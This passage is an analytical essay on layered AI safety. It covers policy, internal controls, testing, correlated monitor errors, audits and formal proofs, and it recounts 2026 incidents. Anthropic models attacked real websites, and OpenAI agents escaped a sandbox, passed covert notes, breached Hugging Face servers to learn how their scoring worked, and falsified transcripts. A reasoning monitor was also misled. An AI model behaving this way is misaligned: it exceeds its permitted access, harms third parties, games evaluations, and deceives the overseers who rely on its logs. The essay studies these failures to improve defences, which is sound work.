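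Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A simple first stage picked out the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It gave much better evidence than the first search, mainly because it did not depend on staff correctly guessing which tests could have been online. It could still have missed an incident that showed none of the signs the first stage looked for, or one that Claude misjudged.

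In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a badly misaligned model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the company did not notice three attacks on real websites until events elsewhere prompted it to look. He describes the 141,000 transcripts as cases of open internet access, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes, but his objection doesn't depend on the number.

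#### What the models knew

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was part of the simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

To test the explanation, researchers restarted the models partway through their transcripts and edited the evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most of the reruns.

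Anthropic still thinks that properly sealing the environment would have prevented all four incidents. But it now also blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Isolation would have been a sufficient remedy if the models had simply been mistaken.

Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30 per cent figure may therefore overstate the danger, but it may also understate it, because Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated while on the real internet. The drop is encouraging, but neither figure is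 an estimate of how often the models would attack real systems.

The company also replayed the three main incidents against its monitors. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. A separate set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The model's own restraint had failed because of the same false conclusion. A monitor that looked only at network traffic could not have made this mistake, because it would not have read the reasoning.

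#### Changes after the incidents

At the policy level, Anthropic wrote rules for partners that test its models with reduced safeguards. Partners should isolate and monitor the environment, and confirm that each exercise has a solution, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. They should also state boundaries as instructions. If the internet connection is left open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" still sets a clear limit, while "You do not have internet access" is simply false. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the incidents had made it less certain.

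Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models until the partners had adopted the rules, and moved its own high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments. It also paused some riskier training for several weeks. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, though the company expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation matters most for the January incident, because Anthropic had examined that one only in a preliminary way.

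### OpenAI and Hugging Face

For models below the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards only before release. The main model in this incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the policy's most detailed requirements did not apply to it. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access.

The sandbox's only opening was an internal service with internet access, through which OpenAI let agents fetch software they needed to install. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in training learned during May to leave unauthorised notes for one another in this service. They also found a way to make the service send internet requests for them.

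OpenAI's strongest other controls did not cover the evaluations where the incident occurred. The company did not monitor the models' written reasoning in these tests, and it left out the filters and automatic reviewers that protect customers' versions because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

#### The test behind the break-in

The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden flag. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

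Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led people to expect that the best models could carry out an attack of this kind. People were surprised that the models chose to do it. OpenAI had evidence that models were becoming more capable, but it kept a sandbox designed for less capable agents.

Evidence about the models' behaviour came too late. When OpenAI reviewed old training records after the incident, it found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one of the runs that produced the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a high score.

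#### Three missed warnings

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software service to exchange messages, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

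On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control. Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although other employees had seen it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board.

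Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

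OpenAI finally discovered its role in the Hugging Face incident after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Without this further attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn of its role, but it probably still would have, because Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's software service during its own investigation.

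#### The outside investigation

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model access for its analysis.

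OpenAI describes the agents as mainly looking for solutions online, but METR explains their purpose differently. According to METR, the agents had already worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI acknowledges that this belief led many agents to continue, and that its scoring program did not check this. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

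The agents also tried to falsify the record. METR found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, agents had in places made it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded misleading commands. In that case, the transcripts could still mislead anyone who relies on them as evidence, although METR saw only small-scale falsification.

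METR's independence had limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR says the report notes any redactions important to its conclusions. OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the narrower range. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for information about the warning in May and the decisions about how to respond.

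METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This influenced their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

#### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI said in its first disclosure that its Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee would review the incident under the Preparedness Framework. By August, it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever training or evaluations use tools and involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the incident. The rule also covers models that will never be released to customers.

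OpenAI removed the software service from its research sandboxes and put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work. In addition to the 30-minute rule and the later pause, it is setting clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For technical testing, it is training models to stop when a task is broken, and it plans to test the alignment of its internal models as well as the ones it sells.

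OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it. Two weeks before the break-in, staff received an alert, correctly identified the test that caused it, and let the test continue.

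### The three incidents compared

| Incident | Layer that failed first | Layer that caught the failure | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's missing filter | Internal controls: one setting turned off blocking and logging | Unclear, since The Next Web reports no trigger | About 11 months |
| Claude's offline tests | Internal controls: a misconfigured environment left the internet open | Technical testing: a search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and 7 for the fourth |
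| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internal controls: the sandbox had a route to the internet | Internal controls: a security alert at OpenAI, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion | 9 days from the first breach of Hugging Face, or 8 weeks from the first unauthorised internet access through the software service |

The second column requires some judgement. A person reading Anthropic's policy in May 2025 would have expected filters on the feedback platforms, and the software did not provide them. One could still say that the policy layer failed first and the setting only exposed the mistake, because Anthropic's risk assessment had overlooked those platforms. The OpenAI case is harder to classify because the company's policy emphasised release, which helps explain why a powerful research model had weaker protections than a product.

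All three failures occurred among contractors or in tests, away from ordinary customers, where the companies had removed safeguards by mistake or on purpose. Outsiders played a large part in discovering them. Hugging Face found the intrusion into its own systems, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for its incidents. A company with no such prompt might still be unaware of a similar failure.

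Three cases are too few to show which layer usually fails first. Failures of internal controls may simply be easier to recognise and admit than a badly chosen threshold, which can do harm without anyone identifying it as the cause.

The companies also decided what to disclose. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a review by a copy of Claude Mythos 5 with access to the company's internal messages, documents and code. The model objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment, and wrote that the company could have published an abstract version. The review is not independent, because the company's own model wrote it, but it shows that Anthropic did not publish every incident. According to The Next Web, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an outside review of the report but had not used it.

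A company that searches hard for failures will appear to have more of them than one that never looks. Anthropic would have reported three incidents instead of four if it had not gathered more transcripts for METR. No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from that about whether those safeguards work.

Nobody has published a count of the failures that controls prevented. If one company's sandbox stops 999 of 1,000 escape attempts and another's stops one of two, each company has one incident to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the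 companies' investigations. If the logs also included the attempts that controls stopped, outsiders could begin to estimate how often the controls work.

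## Why combine the layers

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both added monitors, isolation and reviews. Companies usually defend such additions by pointing out that no single protection is perfect. This fact can support two quite different arguments.

The backup argument for combining layers is that each one could prevent the harm alone, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. For example, people can escape a building with three fire exits as long as one of them opens. The dependence argument is that each layer does a job the others need, so protection fails if any layer does. For example, a smoke alarm protects people only if its sensor works, its battery is charged and somebody is close enough to hear it.

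The two arguments for having several layers lead to different spending decisions. If the layers back each other up, a company can tolerate a weak one as long as the others are good. But if they depend on each other, the weakest one limits them all.

### Layers as backups

Suppose the imaginary chatbot company has three protections against dangerous requests. A filter reads each request, the model's training leads it to refuse, and another filter reads the answer before the customer sees it. Each protection misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 per cent of dangerous requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

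*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit of combining techniques depends on whether they fail independently. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times, far less often than a single technique with a 1 per cent failure rate. But if all ten fail in the same circumstances, their joint failure rate is still 10 per cent, ten times that of the single technique.

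Real protections fall somewhere in between. Engineers can estimate where by assuming that a fixed share of each component's failures has a common cause, such as vibration or poor maintenance, and that the rest are independent. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains this simple method for machinery. If each protection fails 10 per cent of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, that cause defeats all three protections 1 per cent of the time. The remaining failures, 9 per cent for each protection, coincide only 0.07 per cent of the time (0.09³). The joint failure rate is therefore about 1.07 per cent, more than ten times the rate if all failures were independent.

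About 93 per cent of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so a fourth protection with the same weakness would reduce the rate only to 1.01 per cent. Halving the failures from that cause would reduce it to about 0.57 per cent.

The one-tenth share is only an assumption. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry has led the study of such failures, and that its first guideline on modelling them dates from 1975. AI companies have had much less time to record which protections failed together, and they publish few of their records.

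### What protections share

Deadline pressure is probably the most common reason that separate protections weaken at the same time in an AI company. As a launch approaches, testers try fewer attacks, managers approve exceptions faster and engineers postpone connecting the last channel to the filter.

Shared staff have a similar effect, as with the biologist's list of dangerous topics. So does shared software, as with the single setting behind Anthropic's missing filter.

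A newer shared cause of failure is using the same AI model, or a closely related one, to do the work and to check it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) considers an AI agent that writes code and an AI reviewer that sees only the code. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can check only whether the code is consistent with itself. If both models tend to miss the same errors, together they miss nearly as many as either would alone. A written requirement gives the reviewer something to compare the code with, which is one way policy makes testing more independent.

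Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the problem. If two checkers wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims and a second accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time. If the second checker errs only on claims that the first also gets wrong, the figure is 5 per cent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5 per cent, five times the independent rate.

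Using checkers from different developers does not necessarily reduce the number of errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to label claims as true or false based on the internal activity of 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both were wrong. Shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. The accuracy of each checker mattered at least as much as its family.

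Larger panels have the same difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

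These studies used factual claims and short language problems, so their figures may not apply to monitors that look for sabotage or misuse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The trend is still worrying because better models may make fewer mistakes while becoming less useful as checks on one another.

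A company can estimate part of the overlap between its checkers' errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues show each checker a claim and its opposite, separately. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two checkers accept both, they share an error. This estimate is a minimum because it misses errors where a checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

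A checker that shares some weaknesses can still be worth having. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse straight after responding. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless conversations. The 78 per cent figure does not cover harmful conversations that both systems missed. Since June, however, the self-assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found, which is better evidence that they add to those methods.

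Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others to one that fails less often. For example, suppose a company already has a filter that misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If it adds a second filter that misses 5 per cent, all of which the first also misses, 5 per cent of dangerous requests still get past both. If it instead adds a filter that misses 20 per cent, but independently of the first, 2 per cent get past both.

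In a comparison of seven ways of training or designing safe models, the three cheapest shared almost all of the failure modes considered. All three might fail, for instance, if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour. The comparison is theoretical, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. They left out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, but consider these promising additions because they work so differently. A billing count or a network block does not share a language model's blind spots, so adding one may help more than adding another AI judge when several are already in place.

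### When every layer has to work

The dependence argument better describes how the chatbot company's policy, controls and tests relate, because they are mostly not backups for one another. A policy cannot block a request if the filter fails, and a good test result does not protect a channel that has no filter.

Suppose the filter stops 99 per cent of the harmful requests it reads and covers 95 per cent of traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic, the company stops 94.05 per cent of them (0.99 × 0.95) and lets 5.95 per cent through. It can let fewer through by improving the filter, the coverage or both.

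| Change | Filter stops | Traffic covered | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95% | 5.95% |
| Better filter | 99.9% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Wider coverage | 99% | 99% | 1.99% |
| Both | 99.9% | 99% | 1.1% |

The better filter makes only a tenth as many mistakes, but it removes less than one percentage point of the harm because 5 per cent of requests never reach it. Connecting four-fifths of those requests to the filter removes almost four points.

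Policy adds another factor. If the company's list of dangerous topics covers only 90 per cent of the harmful requests that people send, the company stops 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85 per cent, of them. Tests drawn from the same list cannot reveal the 10 per cent that the list misses.

Backups often contain chains of this kind too. OpenAI calls its staged controls "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle", and at the research stage its monitoring is a backup for its isolation. But monitoring works only if the monitor detects the escape, someone responds in time and the stop mechanism works. OpenAI's delay in September 2026, for example, came after detection. If the three steps succeed 95, 90 and 99 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds about 85 per cent of the time. Using only the monitor's test score of 95 per cent in the backup calculation would put the miss rate at 5 per cent,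 when it is actually about 15 per cent.

### Where to spend next

Based on the figures in the table, the next investment should go to internal controls, specifically coverage. This assumes that the two improvements cost about the same, that the filter stops 99 per cent of attacks, and that harmful requests are spread evenly. If attackers look for the uncovered channel, the case for coverage is stronger, because a better filter would not affect them.

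The case for covering more traffic is weaker if the uncovered traffic is unusually safe. Suppose it comes from vetted employees who send only 0.5 per cent of all harmful requests. The company then lets about 1.5 per cent of harmful requests through. The better filter would reduce this to 0.6 per cent, while connecting four-fifths of the uncovered traffic to the existing filter would reduce it only to 1.1 per cent. The two investments stop the same number of harmful requests when about 1.1 per cent of them come through the uncovered channels. A company should be careful about assuming it is below that figure, since Anthropic's unfiltered contractors were also supposed to be doing ordinary work.

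The filter may also be worse than its score. If it stops only 80 per cent of the requests it checks from skilled attackers, the company lets through 24 per cent of all their requests. Raising coverage to 99 per cent reduces that share to about 21 per cent, but improving the filter so that it stops 90 per cent reduces it to 14.5 per cent. Testing is then the better investment, first to find the weakness and then to guide the repair.

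A company that has a well-tested filter but does not know how much it covers should probably have outside experts review the list of dangerous topics first, then count and connect the missing channels, and only then pursue a better filter. The review comes first because it is cheap and a gap in the list would affect everything else. Anthropic's recent spending partly follows this logic. It has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its most advanced agents, though "most" leaves some uses uncovered.

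### The published case for layered audits

*Auditing large language models*, by Mökander and colleagues, is one of the earlier detailed proposals for combining audits of an organisation with audits of its technology. In its proposal, governance audits examine the developer's procedures, accountability and quality management. Model audits examine a model's abilities and limits after its initial training but before anyone adapts it for a particular product. Application audits examine the finished products and continue as long as people use them.

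The scheme is based on seven claims about what auditing a language model requires. One is that checking compliance is not enough, because standards are immature and the same model may be used in thousands of products. Another is that auditors must be independent of the developer but also need its active cooperation. A third is that some auditing must continue after release, because nobody can foresee every use.

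Their main argument for coordination is that the audits depend on one another. Continuous monitoring of a product requires a monitoring plan, and only a governance audit can verify that the developer has one. The developer also needs findings from products in use to improve its procedures. They call the three types of audit "individually necessary" and say that they provide effective assurance only when coordinated.

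The paper proposes only three layers because so many companies build on a model that auditing the governance of each one would be impractical. This is a reasonable compromise, but a hospital or bank that uses the model might have its product audited without anyone examining who is allowed to change it.

The claim that these activities are "jointly sufficient" to identify the risks is harder to accept. The 2026 incidents happened in tests and on contractor platforms, which an audit of a model before deployment or of a finished product would probably not have covered. A governance audit might have found the problems, since Mökander and colleagues want it to cover safeguards on high-risk projects that developers prefer not to discuss. But the auditors would have had to examine the connections and settings as well as the procedures.

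Gomez and colleagues compare audits at the model, system and governance levels by how quickly the findings go out of date, what the audits cost and how much they delay a release.

| Audit level | Speed at which assurance decays | Cost | Delay to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High |
| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Low | High | Medium |

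Model audit results go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new methods and developers keep changing their models. Model audits also need scarce specialists and can directly delay a release. System audits cover controls that change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills. Governance audits rely mainly on interviews and documents.

These ratings are judgements with short explanations. Gomez and colleagues did not time any audits or measure how long the findings stayed valid, and some of the ratings are debatable. Governance may change slowly at most companies, but Anthropic's safety policy went through nine versions in less than three years, about one every four months, so an audit of compliance with it could be out of date by the next quarter.

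The low decay rating for combined audits also relies on the backup argument. Gomez and colleagues reason that one layer can detect or compensate for deterioration in another. This is plausible if a new jailbreak defeats the filter but monitoring catches the people using the jailbreak. However, if the auditors' overall conclusion depends on a current test of the filter, the conclusion goes out of date as soon as the test does, so a combined audit may decay as quickly as its fastest-changing part.

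Little direct evidence shows that combining the layers produces safer systems. Kim and colleagues call evidence about process and evidence about results "complementary but incomplete signals", and do not claim to show that a better process causes better results. Showing this would require following many systems in different fields for a long time. The case for combining the layers therefore rests mostly on the argument that they depend on one another, and on incidents in which one layer failed to reveal a fault in another.

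### Objections to adding layers

Extra layers take time and money. OpenAI expected its new monitoring to add about 20 per cent to its computing costs. Gomez and colleagues warn that the interviews and document requests in frequent audits can exhaust staff, including those responsible for safety. Expensive protections also give companies a reason to skip them, and Dung and Mai count this as a separate failure mode.

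Some layers need far more resources than others. Claude's self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to add only a few words. Companies can also remove layers that add little. In Kohli's study, five judges provided about 90 per cent of the independent information that nine did, so a company with nine similar judges could drop four and use the freed resources for a different kind of check.

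A more serious drawback is that people may feel less responsible when several teams share a task. If the policy team, the engineers and the testers can each blame the others after a failure, adding an auditor gives them one more person to blame. The best remedy is to make one named person responsible for the overall result, with authority over everyone whose work it depends on. Layered auditing can help, since Mökander and colleagues list mapping roles and responsibilities among the main tasks of a governance audit. The map is useful only if it also covers the handovers between teams.

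People may also work less carefully when they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults. Two equally careful, independent reviewers would together miss 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses 30 per cent, together they miss 9 per cent, which is barely better than one careful reviewer. To prevent this, a company can hide each reviewer's conclusion from the other until both have finished, and test each separately with planted faults. It should also avoid telling the testers that a later monitor will catch whatever they miss.

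Finally, layers can produce paperwork without improving safety. Gomez and colleagues cite the American credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach. But it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software, and attackers exploited them. Another policy review would probably have found the documents in good order.

The objection is a good argument against adding more layers of the same kind. Equifax needed somebody to scan its computers for known weaknesses and check that staff had fixed them, which is a technical test of an internal control. Before adding a layer, a company should be able to name a failure that the new layer would catch and the existing ones would miss. It can then create a harmless version of that failure and see whether the new layer catches it. If nobody can name such a failure, the company should probably spend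 the money elsewhere.

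## Arguments that one layer is enough

A company that drops layers which add little might ask whether it needs more than one. Policy, internal controls and technical testing each have defenders, but most of them claim less than their slogans imply. One layer is enough only if a company could drop the other two without leaving the public worse protected. People who say a layer should come first are recommending only an order of work, or a main target for the law. A company that has never tested its filter still needs a policy, but it should probably test the filter before it rewrites the policy.

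### Certify the product

The case for testing alone comes from ordinary product safety. A person buying a car doesn't need to know how the manufacturer is run, as long as the brakes stop the car within the required distance. A regulator specifies the result, a laboratory measures it, and the manufacturer can reach it by any method it likes. Because only the result counts, good procedures don't make up for bad brakes, and a small company can pass without a compliance department.

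This works for some AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for a different approach to AI in general but accept that an AI-assisted braking system should meet the same performance test as any other braking system. American regulators also approve medicines one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that this suits medicines because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and because a company seldom does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory.

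Testing alone would be enough only if the test measured the harms that matter, people used the tested version, and only the finished product could cause harm. Brakes come close to meeting all three conditions, but a frontier model meets none. Its users keep finding new purposes for it, and its developer keeps changing its instructions, tools and filters. It can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a certificate issued at release would have come too late.

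Some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. A developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent this. In each case, the developer's models could still pass every test.

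Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Testers who examined them separately might pass both, although the agent could become dangerous if it could consult the other model.

Even a self-driving car can be hard to certify as a product. Coglianese and Crum recount a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, in which the car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human driver, who was supposed to take over, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that more testing at night might have revealed the software's weakness. But the car was safe only if the driver paid attention, and the company needed an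 internal control to make sure of that.

### Guarantees instead of samples

A more ambitious version of the argument accepts that ordinary tests are too weak and would replace them with mathematical methods. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its protections within a day of its release. In the worst case, detecting a planted backdoor could be about as hard as breaking encryption. The paper therefore calls for developers of the most dangerous systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee.

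They compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too, but engineers clearly gained a great deal from being able to calculate in advance whether a bridge would stand.

A guarantee of this kind has three components. Consider an AI program that controls an insulin pump:

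- *The world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. For the pump, it describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise.
- *The safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of the pump causing dangerously low blood sugar stays below one in a million per year.
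- *The verifier* checks whether the program meets the specification in every situation that the world model allows, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

A proof covers every situation, whereas a tester tries a sample and infers the rest. Where nobody can find a full proof, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

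The guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification. Let ε be the proved upper bound on the chance of harm if both are right, and let δ be the chance that one of them is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in 100 million and δ is one in 100, the bound is just over 1 per cent. Making ε a hundred times smaller would hardly change the bound, so the engineers would do better to use the time to check whether the model of the patient is right.

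Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing δ by building a world model that overestimates the dangers where feasible, and by having the verifier use several models and specifications at once. This seems promising for an insulin pump, because doctors can measure how patients respond. For a chatbot that discusses biology, the world model would have to predict what a reader does with an answer, and nobody knows how to write such a model.

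The proposal also depends on the other two layers. By definition, the specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which should ideally come from collective deliberation, so someone has to make a policy decision before anyone can begin the mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that technical solutions are not sufficient unless people put them into practice globally. Their claim that the most dangerous systems need a guarantee is compatible with also needing policy and internal controls.

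### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Until recently, the easiest objection to formal proof was the amount of expert work it required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took experts about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) largely removed that objection. In a project with a company called Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of reusable code).

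The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs, a technique called fuzzing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs and show that each compiled program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

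No amount of fuzzing could have established this, because a 64-megabyte input has about 512 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 512 million possible inputs of that size alone. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to patch some of them before it could complete the proofs.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to read them all because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. An AI that writes an invalid proof has to try again, so proofs are one of the few kinds of AI output that people can trust without trusting the AI.

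The proofs leave several matters open, however.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs | Other ways in which software might call the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Faults that appear only when several tasks run at once |
| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Other processors, and any errors in the model |
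| No crashes, memory errors or failed checks | Wrong answers from a program that finishes normally |

Researchers are already reducing some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) announces a proof that covers an entire program running on Linux on an x86 processor. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. The proof covers the finished machine code, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

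The last row of the table is different, because more computing power cannot determine what a program ought to do. A library that turned every photograph upside down could still satisfy the no-crash proof. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing proofs to defining the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software toolkits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not show that the code is correct. Their argument holds even though they work for a company that sells verification and would benefit if clients still needed experts.

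Partial verification can also mislead people about the rest of a system. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in software whose makers had announced a project to verify all its core components. The proofs had established strong properties, but only for certain parts. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but still does not feel confident when told that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for so many different things.

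None of this work proves anything about how an AI model behaves. The libraries are ordinary programs, and "does not help anyone make a weapon" is much harder to write in mathematics than "does not crash". In AI assurance, proofs will probably be most useful for the software around a model, such as its sandbox, its access controls and the switch that stops it.
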